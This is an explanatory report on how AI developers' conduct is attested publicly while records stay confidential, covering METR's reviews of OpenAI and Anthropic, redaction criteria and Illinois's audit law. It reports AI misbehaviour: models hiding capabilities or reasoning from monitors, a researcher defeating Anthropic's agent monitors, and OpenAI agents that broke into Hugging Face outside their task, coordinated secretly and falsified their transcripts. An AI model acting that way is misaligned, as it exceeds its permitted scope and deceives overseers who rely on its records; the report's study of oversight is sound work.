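# Public attestations and registries of AI developer conduct that keep the underlying records confidential

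## What does it mean to publish an outcome but not the record behind it?

An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party that a claim is true. An AI developer can issue one about itself or obtain one from someone else. The claim might be that the developer tested a model before release, followed its own safety policy or passed an audit. The evidence behind the statement (test logs, internal memos, the auditor's file) often stays confidential. The public then sees only an outcome, which may be a verdict, a grade, a count or a list of exceptions.

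The arrangement is common outside AI. Companies show sensitive information to financial auditors, laboratories that test consumer products, and penetration testers, who try to break into a client's systems at the client's request. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws on these precedents and proposes something similar for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

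### Developer X and its files

An invented case makes the parts easier to tell apart. Developer X has released a model, M. It claims that it ran every dangerous-capability test its policy requires before releasing M, and that it acted on the results. (A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone to, for instance, write working attack code or make a pathogen.) If the claim is true, Developer X should hold most of the following:

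- the safety policy, in the version in force on the day of release, with its list of required tests;
- the test questions, the answer keys and the instructions for running them;
- M's raw answers, the scoring logs and an identifier for the exact version of M that sat each test;
- the internal report that compares the scores with the policy's thresholds;
- the minutes of the release meeting, the sign-off and any written objections from staff;
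- engineering records of what changed after a bad result, such as a new safeguard or a postponed launch.

Some of what happened may not be recorded in any file. If a manager overruled an objection in a corridor conversation, only an interview will reveal it.

Suppose Developer X claims that it ran every required test on M and acted on the results. A verifier, the party that examines the underlying record and vouches for the outcome, finds that the policy requires twelve tests, and that Developer X ran eleven of them on the version of M it released and one on a version two weeks older. The verifier thinks the difference is too small to matter and publishes "requirement met". A reader who sees only those words cannot know that the verifier had to make a judgement. Another verifier might have published "met, with one exception" from the same files.

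Developer X's claim that it ran its tests does not show that M is safe. Safety is hard to establish from test records because, as *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains, a model that hides a harmful objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. The claim also does not show that the policy required the right tests. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) gives the example of a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element, and so cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe.

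### Who speaks, who has seen the record and who can check

Most of the vocabulary comes from conformity assessment, the field that includes product testing, inspection and certification. Carnahan and Phelps describe its usual sequence: someone states a requirement, someone gathers evidence, and someone decides whether the evidence shows that the product or process meets the requirement. An attestation follows from that decision, and later checks, called surveillance, keep it valid. Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, summarize attestation as the question "Who says its performance has been demonstrated?" and surveillance as "What about assurances next week?" A test belongs to the evidence stage. To get from M's score on a biology test to an attestation, someone has to compare the score with a requirement and put their name to the conclusion.

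| Term | Who speaks | Who has seen the record | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation (also "declaration") | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside, unless the developer grants access |
| Certification: an attestation by a third party that something meets a named standard, usually for a limited time | The certifying body | The certifying body, as far as its access went | Another body with the same access |
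| Audit: a systematic examination against criteria fixed beforehand | The auditor, in a report that may stay private | The auditor | Another auditor with the same access |
| Registry: a public list of who has made, received or lost an attestation or registration | The keeper of the list | Possibly nobody at the registry, which may have seen only the certificate | Anyone can check that an entry exists; few can check that it is right |

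ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, sorts those who do the checking into three parties. The first party provides the thing being assessed. The second party has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. If a consultant checks Developer X's files on Developer X's behalf and under its control, the work is still first-party. Regulators that enforce consumer-protection law count as second parties under the standard. According to NIST's slides, a third party still has a financial interest in the assessment itself, which limits its independence.

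Under the ISO/IEC standard, an attestation has a scope, meaning the range of things it covers, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. An attestation also "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", in the standard's wording. A customer of Developer X can therefore learn from a certificate what somebody concluded about a stated object at a stated time. If the conclusion was wrong, any remedy for the customer depends on contracts and laws.

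### Why the record stays closed

Developer X has several reasons to keep its files to itself, and they differ from one file to the next.

The most obvious reason to keep the records confidential is to protect trade secrets, since the scoring logs and internal reports may show competitors how Developer X trained M. A document that describes how engineers protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) would also help a thief steal them. Some test results contain dangerous knowledge. If M gave a usable answer to a question about a pathogen, publishing the transcript would give everyone that answer. The records may also hold personal data about users or staff, and privacy law limits what a company can do with it. Brundage and colleagues also cite export controls as a reason, because these can restrict foreign nationals' access to certain technical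 information.

Test questions need to stay secret because, once they are public, a developer can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores much less meaningful. The questions should therefore be kept from the developer as well as the public. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without the auditor's consent. They also note that in biology the answer key itself can be hazardous.

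*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists damage to reputation and exposure to lawsuits as two more motives for confidentiality. Both are about protecting the company, and a sceptic may reasonably give them less weight than the risk of spreading a recipe for a pathogen. But Kolt and colleagues also warn that if the law obliges developers to disclose whatever their safety tests find, some may test less rigorously, which would hurt the public as well.

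### The developer's word, and the case for publishing everything

Developer X's own announcement that it followed its policy is not enough, partly because X has conflicting incentives. It wants to release M quickly but also has to judge whether M is ready, and Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a check or sign off early. Announcements also omit information. Public material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. A company can report selectively without stating anything false. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) lists the usual forms of selective reporting: favourable metrics, omissions and unrepresentative test sets.

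Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022) reported that NIST had advised US federal agencies to accept software vendors' own attestations of secure development unless a risk assessment called for second- or third-party attestation. The Defense Department, however, had begun a programme of independent checks after finding contractors' self-attestations unreliable. Self-attestation remains in use because it is quick and cheap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported test results as highly feasible within a year, but says they provide "very little confidence" on their own.

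There is a strong case for publishing the full record when the developer's word is not enough. A competent and honest private verifier may still miss something, and outsiders will never find the mistake if they cannot examine the evidence. Publication opens the record to people whom neither the developer nor the verifier chose, including hostile ones. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, though they note that a fragile claim may still be true. By that definition, most attestations about confidential records are fragile for the general public, even where a second auditor could repeat the work.

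Publishing the records also has limits. Developer X would still decide which files existed to publish, so an archive could look complete and still lack the most important memo. Many records also need an expert to interpret them. Some disclosures, such as publishing a pathogen protocol, do harm that can't be reversed, whereas a wrong verdict can be corrected. Confidentiality probably needs a separate reason for each kind of record, so that a dangerous transcript stays closed while the list of required tests, which reveals very little, is published. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that frontier developers could and should publish more than they do.

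### Four routes to a credible outcome

Suppose much of Developer X's file has to stay confidential. An outsider might still come to believe the outcome in any of four ways, and a scheme may combine them.

**The developer's own signed statement.** Developer X publishes its claim, signed by an executive, perhaps with a table of scores. Readers must trust that the developer is honest and has left out nothing important. The signature is still of some use because it ties a named person to exact wording that later evidence could contradict.

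A third-party auditor can read the files under a confidentiality agreement, perhaps at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues propose that the full report go to the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, the conclusions and the degree of confidence, rated on a proposed four-step scale called the AI Assurance Levels, and the auditor could attest that the summary is fair. For Developer X, that summary might give the number of required tests, the number run on the released version and any exceptions. Readers have to trust that the auditor is competent and independent, and saw enough.

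If Developer X sends its records to a regulator, the public may learn only that it did so, or that the regulator took no action. Kolt and colleagues propose that details of architecture, data and upcoming training runs go only to government, while risk assessments, incidents and safeguards also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a related design for treaties, in which companies confidentially declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for, and a verifier checks the declarations without access to model weights. When a regulator holds the records, the public has to trust officials to understand them, protect them and act on them. The records may also be inaccurate. Kolt and colleagues name misreporting, deliberate or inadvertent, as a threat to the whole scheme,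 and suggest legal sanctions and approved auditors as remedies.

Developer X publishes a test score with a technical proof that a particular model produced it. The proof may be mathematical (a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the statement is true), or it may come from a protected area of a processor, as in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The reader has to trust the mathematics or the chip, and also that the model and the questions were the right ones.

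Digital signatures can strengthen any of the four. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols* proposes that developers or accredited third parties sign a standard file containing hashes of datasets and audit documents. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The paper argues that regulators and customers would then need to trust only the integrity of the verification chain. That goes too far for a claim like Developer X's, because a hash can show that nobody has edited the minutes of the release meeting since they were signed, but not that the minutes were accurate in the first place.

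### Claims about a computation and claims about conduct

Developer X's one sentence contains claims of two kinds, and they need different evidence.

A provider that reports "M answered 31 per cent of these questions correctly" is claiming that a given program, run on given inputs, gave a given result. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) notes that a dishonest provider could make up such results if there were no way to verify them, and describes how a provider can prove them while keeping its model's weights private. The provider publishes the result, a proof that the model produced it and a hash of the weights. When the provider later answers a customer, it can attach a proof with the same hash, which lets the customer confirm that the model in use is the one that earned the score.

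"Developer X acted on the results" is a claim about conduct, covering how people discussed a report, what they decided and whether they changed anything. To check it, a verifier needs the decision logs, the minutes and probably some interviews, and then has to judge whether the response was adequate. If M scored above a threshold and Developer X added a filter that blocks a tenth of harmful requests, the policy may not settle whether Developer X acted on the result, and no calculation can settle it.

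A claim that a developer did something in "every" case is only as reliable as the list of cases it was checked against. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) discusses the same problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. To check that an agent follows a policy, a verifier needs the policy's text, the version in force and records with all the required fields. If a field is missing, the right verdict is "undecidable". To check that the agent's logs are complete, the verifier needs a second record that the agent does not write, and even then it cannot check for events that the second record misses.

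The same reasoning applies to Developer X. A verifier can find a missing test by comparing the test logs with the policy's list. But if Developer X ran one test five times and kept only the best result, its logs may show nothing wrong. The verifier would need other evidence, such as records of how much computing power the company used and for what.

Brundage and colleagues give a sample audit conclusion that contains both kinds of claim in one sentence. In it, the auditor reports having reproduced the company's capability tests and having "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The release gate is the set of conditions a model must meet before launch. A technical proof could in principle replace much of the first claim, but the second depends on someone's reading of documents that the public will not see.

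## What have outside reviewers with private access been able to publish about AI developers?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has published the fullest accounts by people who have read an AI developer's confidential files. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer, and the other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free usage credits.

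In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked readers not to think of GPT-4 or Claude as "audited", because at that point it had only run informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement. METR has since been able to publish more, on terms that vary by developer and project.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

An evaluator who has only the finished model can misread its scores. If the developer had trained the model to hide a skill, or had edited the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") it produces before answering, the scores would look reassuring but be unreliable, and only the developer would know.

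When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it dealt with this problem through an "assurance checklist". METR wrote down the assumptions its conclusions depended on and asked OpenAI about them. The text of a similar list, which METR sent to Anthropic, appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company states whether it can confirm each assumption and briefly explains its answer. The assumptions include these:

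- the developer did not train the model in a way that quietly reduces a dangerous capability;
- METR sees the raw chain of thought, and the developer did not train the model to make its reasoning look harmless;
- nobody saw the model underperform on purpose during training, and monitoring that should have caught it was running;
- METR's access is good enough to get results close to the best the company has seen internally;
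- the company has not held back anything else that researchers would consider essential.

Anthropic's answers to METR are self-attestations made in private. They are better evidence than a press release because they respond to precise questions that Anthropic did not choose. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which gives anyone who knows an answer is wrong a chance to object.

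OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The public did not see the full exchange. Sato, who works at METR, wrote in an online comment that before publication METR had removed details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August. Sato added that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. Readers could therefore learn that OpenAI had given assurances and that METR found them useful. But if an assurance later turned out to be false, readers would find it hard to prove without the exact wording.

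### The October 2025 pilot at Anthropic

In a pilot report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, which it defined as harmful autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's job was to judge this argument and comment on what Anthropic planned to cut from the public version. METR started on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October.

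METR saw both the full and redacted versions of the report. Anthropic also shared a draft review by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold in its safety policy. METR then asked follow-up questions, which Anthropic answered in writing and on calls.

One of these questions led Anthropic to revise several sections of the report. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep suspicious reasoning out of the text that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. METR was able to describe this correction even though Anthropic's checklist answers remain unpublished. Anthropic seems to have been mistaken rather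 than dishonest, and a statement signed by Anthropic alone would have repeated the mistake.

Some of the other checks were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but it had completed only one interview by the time of publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model.

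The non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR explained that both sides had an "informal understanding" that the review was meant to catch leaks, not to approve conclusions about safety. That understanding would not have bound Anthropic if it had disliked the text, so readers have to draw some reassurance from the fact that it changed nothing.

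METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had been overconfident about detecting bad reasoning that a model never writes down. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version raised 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed its report in the meantime. Readers saw only the final versions of the review and the report.

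### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 with METR, including five passages that Anthropic would redact from the public version. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR then published two reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for the February version and another for the March version. METR recommends the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR first received it.

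Readers can compare the two reviews to see what Anthropic changed in response to criticism. The second lists two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones. It still includes METR's main objections that the model may have recognized it was being tested and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on its abilities.

METR also marked some points as "resolved by private correspondence". For example, it had asked why the new model refused less often to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained privately, and METR dropped the objection without publishing the explanation.

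Elsewhere, METR did publish what it had learned privately. It disclosed that an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments had failed for 4% of them, and that one set of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems. METR said these problems made it slightly more inclined to expect errors in the rest of the report.

Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of these reviews. It could also redact sensitive information, but METR could then tell readers that something had been redacted. METR ended up only rephrasing one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

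METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. One of its sharper criticisms did not require private access. Anthropic wrote in its report that none of the 16 surveyed staff thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but its system card, the document it publishes alongside a model, shows that five of them first answered more positively and changed their answers after the company followed up.

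### A conclusion without adequate evidence

In May 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic document, the section of the February 2026 Risk Report on AI systems that automate research and development. Anthropic concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe through such automation was very low. METR agreed, but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this".

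The evidence rested heavily on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size, Anthropic's framing of it and the lack of finer-grained answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

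Reporting only "reviewer agrees" would have hidden all of this. METR instead gave each claim three separate grades, for whether the information is adequate, whether the reasoning is rigorous, and whether METR agrees.

### What METR's criteria reveal about a redacted passage

METR judged the redactions in the pilot report and the Opus 4.6 report by the same four criteria. Readers learn something different about the redacted text from each criterion.

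METR describes how much the developer removed and on what subjects. Anthropic cut details from the pilot report about its training data filtering, its training methods, the differences between its model generations, and the progress of its internal research. METR attested that the public version marks every cut where it occurs. The Opus 4.6 report had five cuts, each with a footnote. METR's account of the cuts is the firmest of its findings on redactions, because anyone with both versions could check it by comparing them.

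METR checks whether the developer's stated reason for a redaction fits the redacted text. Anthropic labelled four of the Opus 4.6 redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR reported that the labels were appropriate overall, but that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth redaction, and METR would have added operational security.

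METR weighs the developer's legitimate interest in secrecy against the public's interest in knowing, and it found the balance reasonable in both reports. In the Opus 4.6 review, it added that Anthropic could publish some information from one of the passages with little downside, but it did not identify the passage, so readers cannot press for its release. A reviewer less sympathetic to commercial secrecy might have judged the same text differently.

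METR asks whether the missing text matters to its disagreements with the report. In the pilot, the only missing information it considered material to its assessment was estimates of the growth in computing power and details of the differences between models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public statement that it had shared this information with METR, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR said that the hidden text in the Opus 4.6 report had no large influence on its conclusions. This tells readers whether the visible argument holds without the hidden text, but only on the questions METR was asking. A passage that is immaterial to sabotage risk could still matter a great deal to someone who wants to know, for example, where the training data came from.

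All four criteria apply only to text that the developer wrote and then removed, not to facts that it told METR privately and never put in its report. METR said in the Opus 4.6 reviews, and again in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that it had not judged whether leaving such facts out was appropriate. A developer could therefore reduce its number of redactions by writing less.

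### One report on four companies

Some outside reviews start from the developer's own argument, but METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies use AI agents in their own work. It combined this with its own tests, incidents the companies reported privately, and their descriptions of how they monitor agents.

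The companies also answered a questionnaire similar to the earlier GPT-5 checklist. METR lists among its inputs the companies' statements that they did not intentionally train their models' reasoning to look legible. A month later, METR (2026) reused the questionnaire for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, obtaining updated answers from OpenAI on the key claims. METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve that evaluation before METR could post it.

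The four companies had a say in what became public. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised on negotiating the agreements. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company could approve non-public evidence for publication, according to METR's announcement as relayed by Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR states its main conclusions for the companies as a group. It found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. These conclusions don't show whether one of the four companies was much worse than the others. Pooling the findings probably made it easier for the companies to hand over embarrassing material, but it also meant that no company had to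 answer for its own share.

METR ties one of its results to a named company. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, trying to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and it judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Anthropic gave the deepest access METR describes, yet METR's summary singles it out for a weakness, and other developers may wrongly conclude that they are better off granting less access.

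### The Hugging Face investigation

The reviews described so far took place in quiet times, but the next one followed a security breach. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had good reason to want to control how the incident was reported, but it let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work on its premises for six days. The three reviewers published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

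METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct. It also limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour in training since May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The review also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes, so METR's report does not show whether OpenAI has solved the problem.

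OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. In its draft reports, METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice with more data. By the end the team had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board that the agents had secretly used. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

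METR used the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete. It randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI. Some agents had also learned to falsify entries in their own transcripts. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts and could not rule out more.

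METR also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read much of the data because there was so much of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that same model. METR caught the model making errors and said it could not rule out deliberate deception.

OpenAI's rights over the text were broad. It had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general language. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR and OpenAI looked for wording that both could accept to describe the cuts, and the results are visible throughout the report:

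- OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim snippets of agents' reasoning, where METR's private report had over a hundred, and METR put its paraphrases of the rest in curly brackets;
- a bracketed note tells readers that OpenAI removed context about how the main model was trained and used;
- part of one agent's name is missing, and so are some figures.

METR states at the top of the report that, apart from what the notes cover, OpenAI redacted nothing "that was important to our conclusions". Readers can therefore treat the notes as covering every important redaction in the report, though they have to rely on METR's word.

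OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response. METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Few reviewers publicly admit to this kind of pressure, and readers can't easily correct for it because softer emphasis isn't marked in the text the way a bracketed redaction is.

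METR still published a detailed and unflattering account. It reported that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents took part even though they recognized it was outside their task. OpenAI released its own technical report the same week, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) noted. METR had not seen that report beforehand and did not check its claims.

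METR also received less access than it thinks an investigator needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI supplied transcripts and interviews, but METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and the investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. One commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, with legislation to require this after serious incidents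 if companies will not agree.

### Publication terms at other developers

METR's agreements are easier to study than most because METR describes them. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the terms for outside evaluators at eight developers.

| Developer | When evaluators may publish | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After company review and possible redaction | Anthropic writes its own summary of their key findings |
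| OpenAI | Without approval, if they test a released model independently; with approval, if they worked on it before release | OpenAI has the final say over excerpts in its system cards |
| Google DeepMind | No right to publish listed | It pays the evaluators and does not name them; its own staff rate the severity of findings and write the reports |
| xAI | After company review and possible redaction | It does not name the evaluators |
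| Z.ai | Without approval, after release | The evaluator it names is an academy under a Chinese government ministry |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

OpenAI lets evaluators publish without approval only when they test a model that is already on the market, which an outsider could often do without any special agreement. Evaluators need permission to publish work that depends on private access. Z.ai's terms look the most generous, but a right to publish helps the public only if the evaluator is inclined to use it.

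Much of the comparison is self-attestation, because it relies on the companies' answers to the institute's survey. It also describes what evaluators are allowed to do, and the METR cases suggest that companies can be less restrictive in practice than their contracts allow. Anthropic could veto the Opus 4.6 reviews, but it let METR publish both with only one point rephrased.

### Embedded evaluators

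In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators at the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites the agency's report from earlier in October that, in the negotiations that followed, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

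On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the hidden text.

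METR's agreement belongs to the top level of a three-level scheme:

- evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish;
- evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public;
- METR, at the top level, has similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee.

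SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, currently has the weakest right to publish, even though it examines some of the most dangerous material. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider rights afterwards. Keeping hazardous transcripts secret is understandable, but the approval requirement also covers criticism that contains nothing hazardous.

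Anthropic has given up the general veto it held in the Opus 4.6 reviews, and METR now has an explicit right to argue about redactions in public. Reuters reports that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays an account by TechCrunch, instead lists these as categories that Anthropic can have removed from METR's publications. The difference matters because reviewers can at least vouch for redacted material if they have read it.

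Architecture is the most awkward of the three. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR used architectural information to conclude that each company's best model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Much of the case for monitoring a model's chain of thought depends on that conclusion. If METR cannot inspect the architecture of a future Claude model, it may have to accept Anthropic's statement about whether the model has this limit, as it accepted the checklist answers in 2025.

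OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary September agreement in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Under the terms METR described in August, OpenAI could still remove any non-public information from a report about its own agents. To match what Anthropic has given METR, OpenAI would have to limit that right to a few named categories and let the assessors dispute the cuts in public.

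## What do laws make developers publish, and what may they withhold?

METR can publish only what its contracts allow, and developers can refuse to sign them, but a law can require every developer above a certain size to publish something. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier developers. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act and a voluntary code, and the US federal government tests their models under a framework that it refuses to release. These regimes differ in what the public must be able to see, what goes only to governments, who decides on redactions, and what penalties developers face for false or missing statements.

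### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that computing threshold today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), though analysts expect about 30 by 2027.

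From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a safety policy, called a "frontier AI framework", and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it reviews both before release. This turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty, but the company still largely decides what the policy says, so a cautious legal department may prefer vague promises.

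The developer also has to publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model that escapes control. A developer that found its model giving dangerous medical advice to thousands of people could therefore leave that out of the summaries.

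Up to this point the law relies on self-attestation. The annual audit, also due from 2028, adds a third party. The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework;
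- the names of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them;
- the method, and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything "reasonably necessary", but may have to read files on the company's premises and leave without notes or copies.

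The auditor examines compliance only with section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions. Cooley, a law firm, describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the Act. The duty to report safety incidents is in section 15 and the protections for whistleblowers are in section 20, so an auditor could give a clean report to a developer that had concealed an incident from the state that year. A thorough auditor might still find the incident, because the framework has to describe how the developer responds to one.

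### Which copy reaches the state

Law firms have given their clients different accounts of what the authorities receive. Crowell & Moring wrote that the developer must give a copy of the audit report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general "upon request". Cooley wrote that the developer publishes a redacted version and provides "the audit report" to the authorities within 30 days, but did not make clear whether the authorities' copy is redacted. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the developer sends the authorities a redacted copy without being asked.

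The statute supports Levi and colleagues. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website and send a redacted copy to both authorities. A separate clause, probably the source of Crowell & Moring's wording, gives the authorities access to the report on request, but also "with redactions". The state therefore gets a copy automatically, though it may be the same one anybody can download. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) likewise finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version.

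Officials may still obtain the unredacted report. A developer can volunteer it, and the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. The Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected this, since it exempted unredacted reports and the auditor's working papers from freedom-of-information requests when the authorities hold them. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so later investigators should find it intact.

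In routine use, though, Illinois is in a weaker position to judge redactions than METR was when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report. METR compared the full and redacted texts and told readers whether the redactions mattered, while Illinois officials may have only the redacted text.

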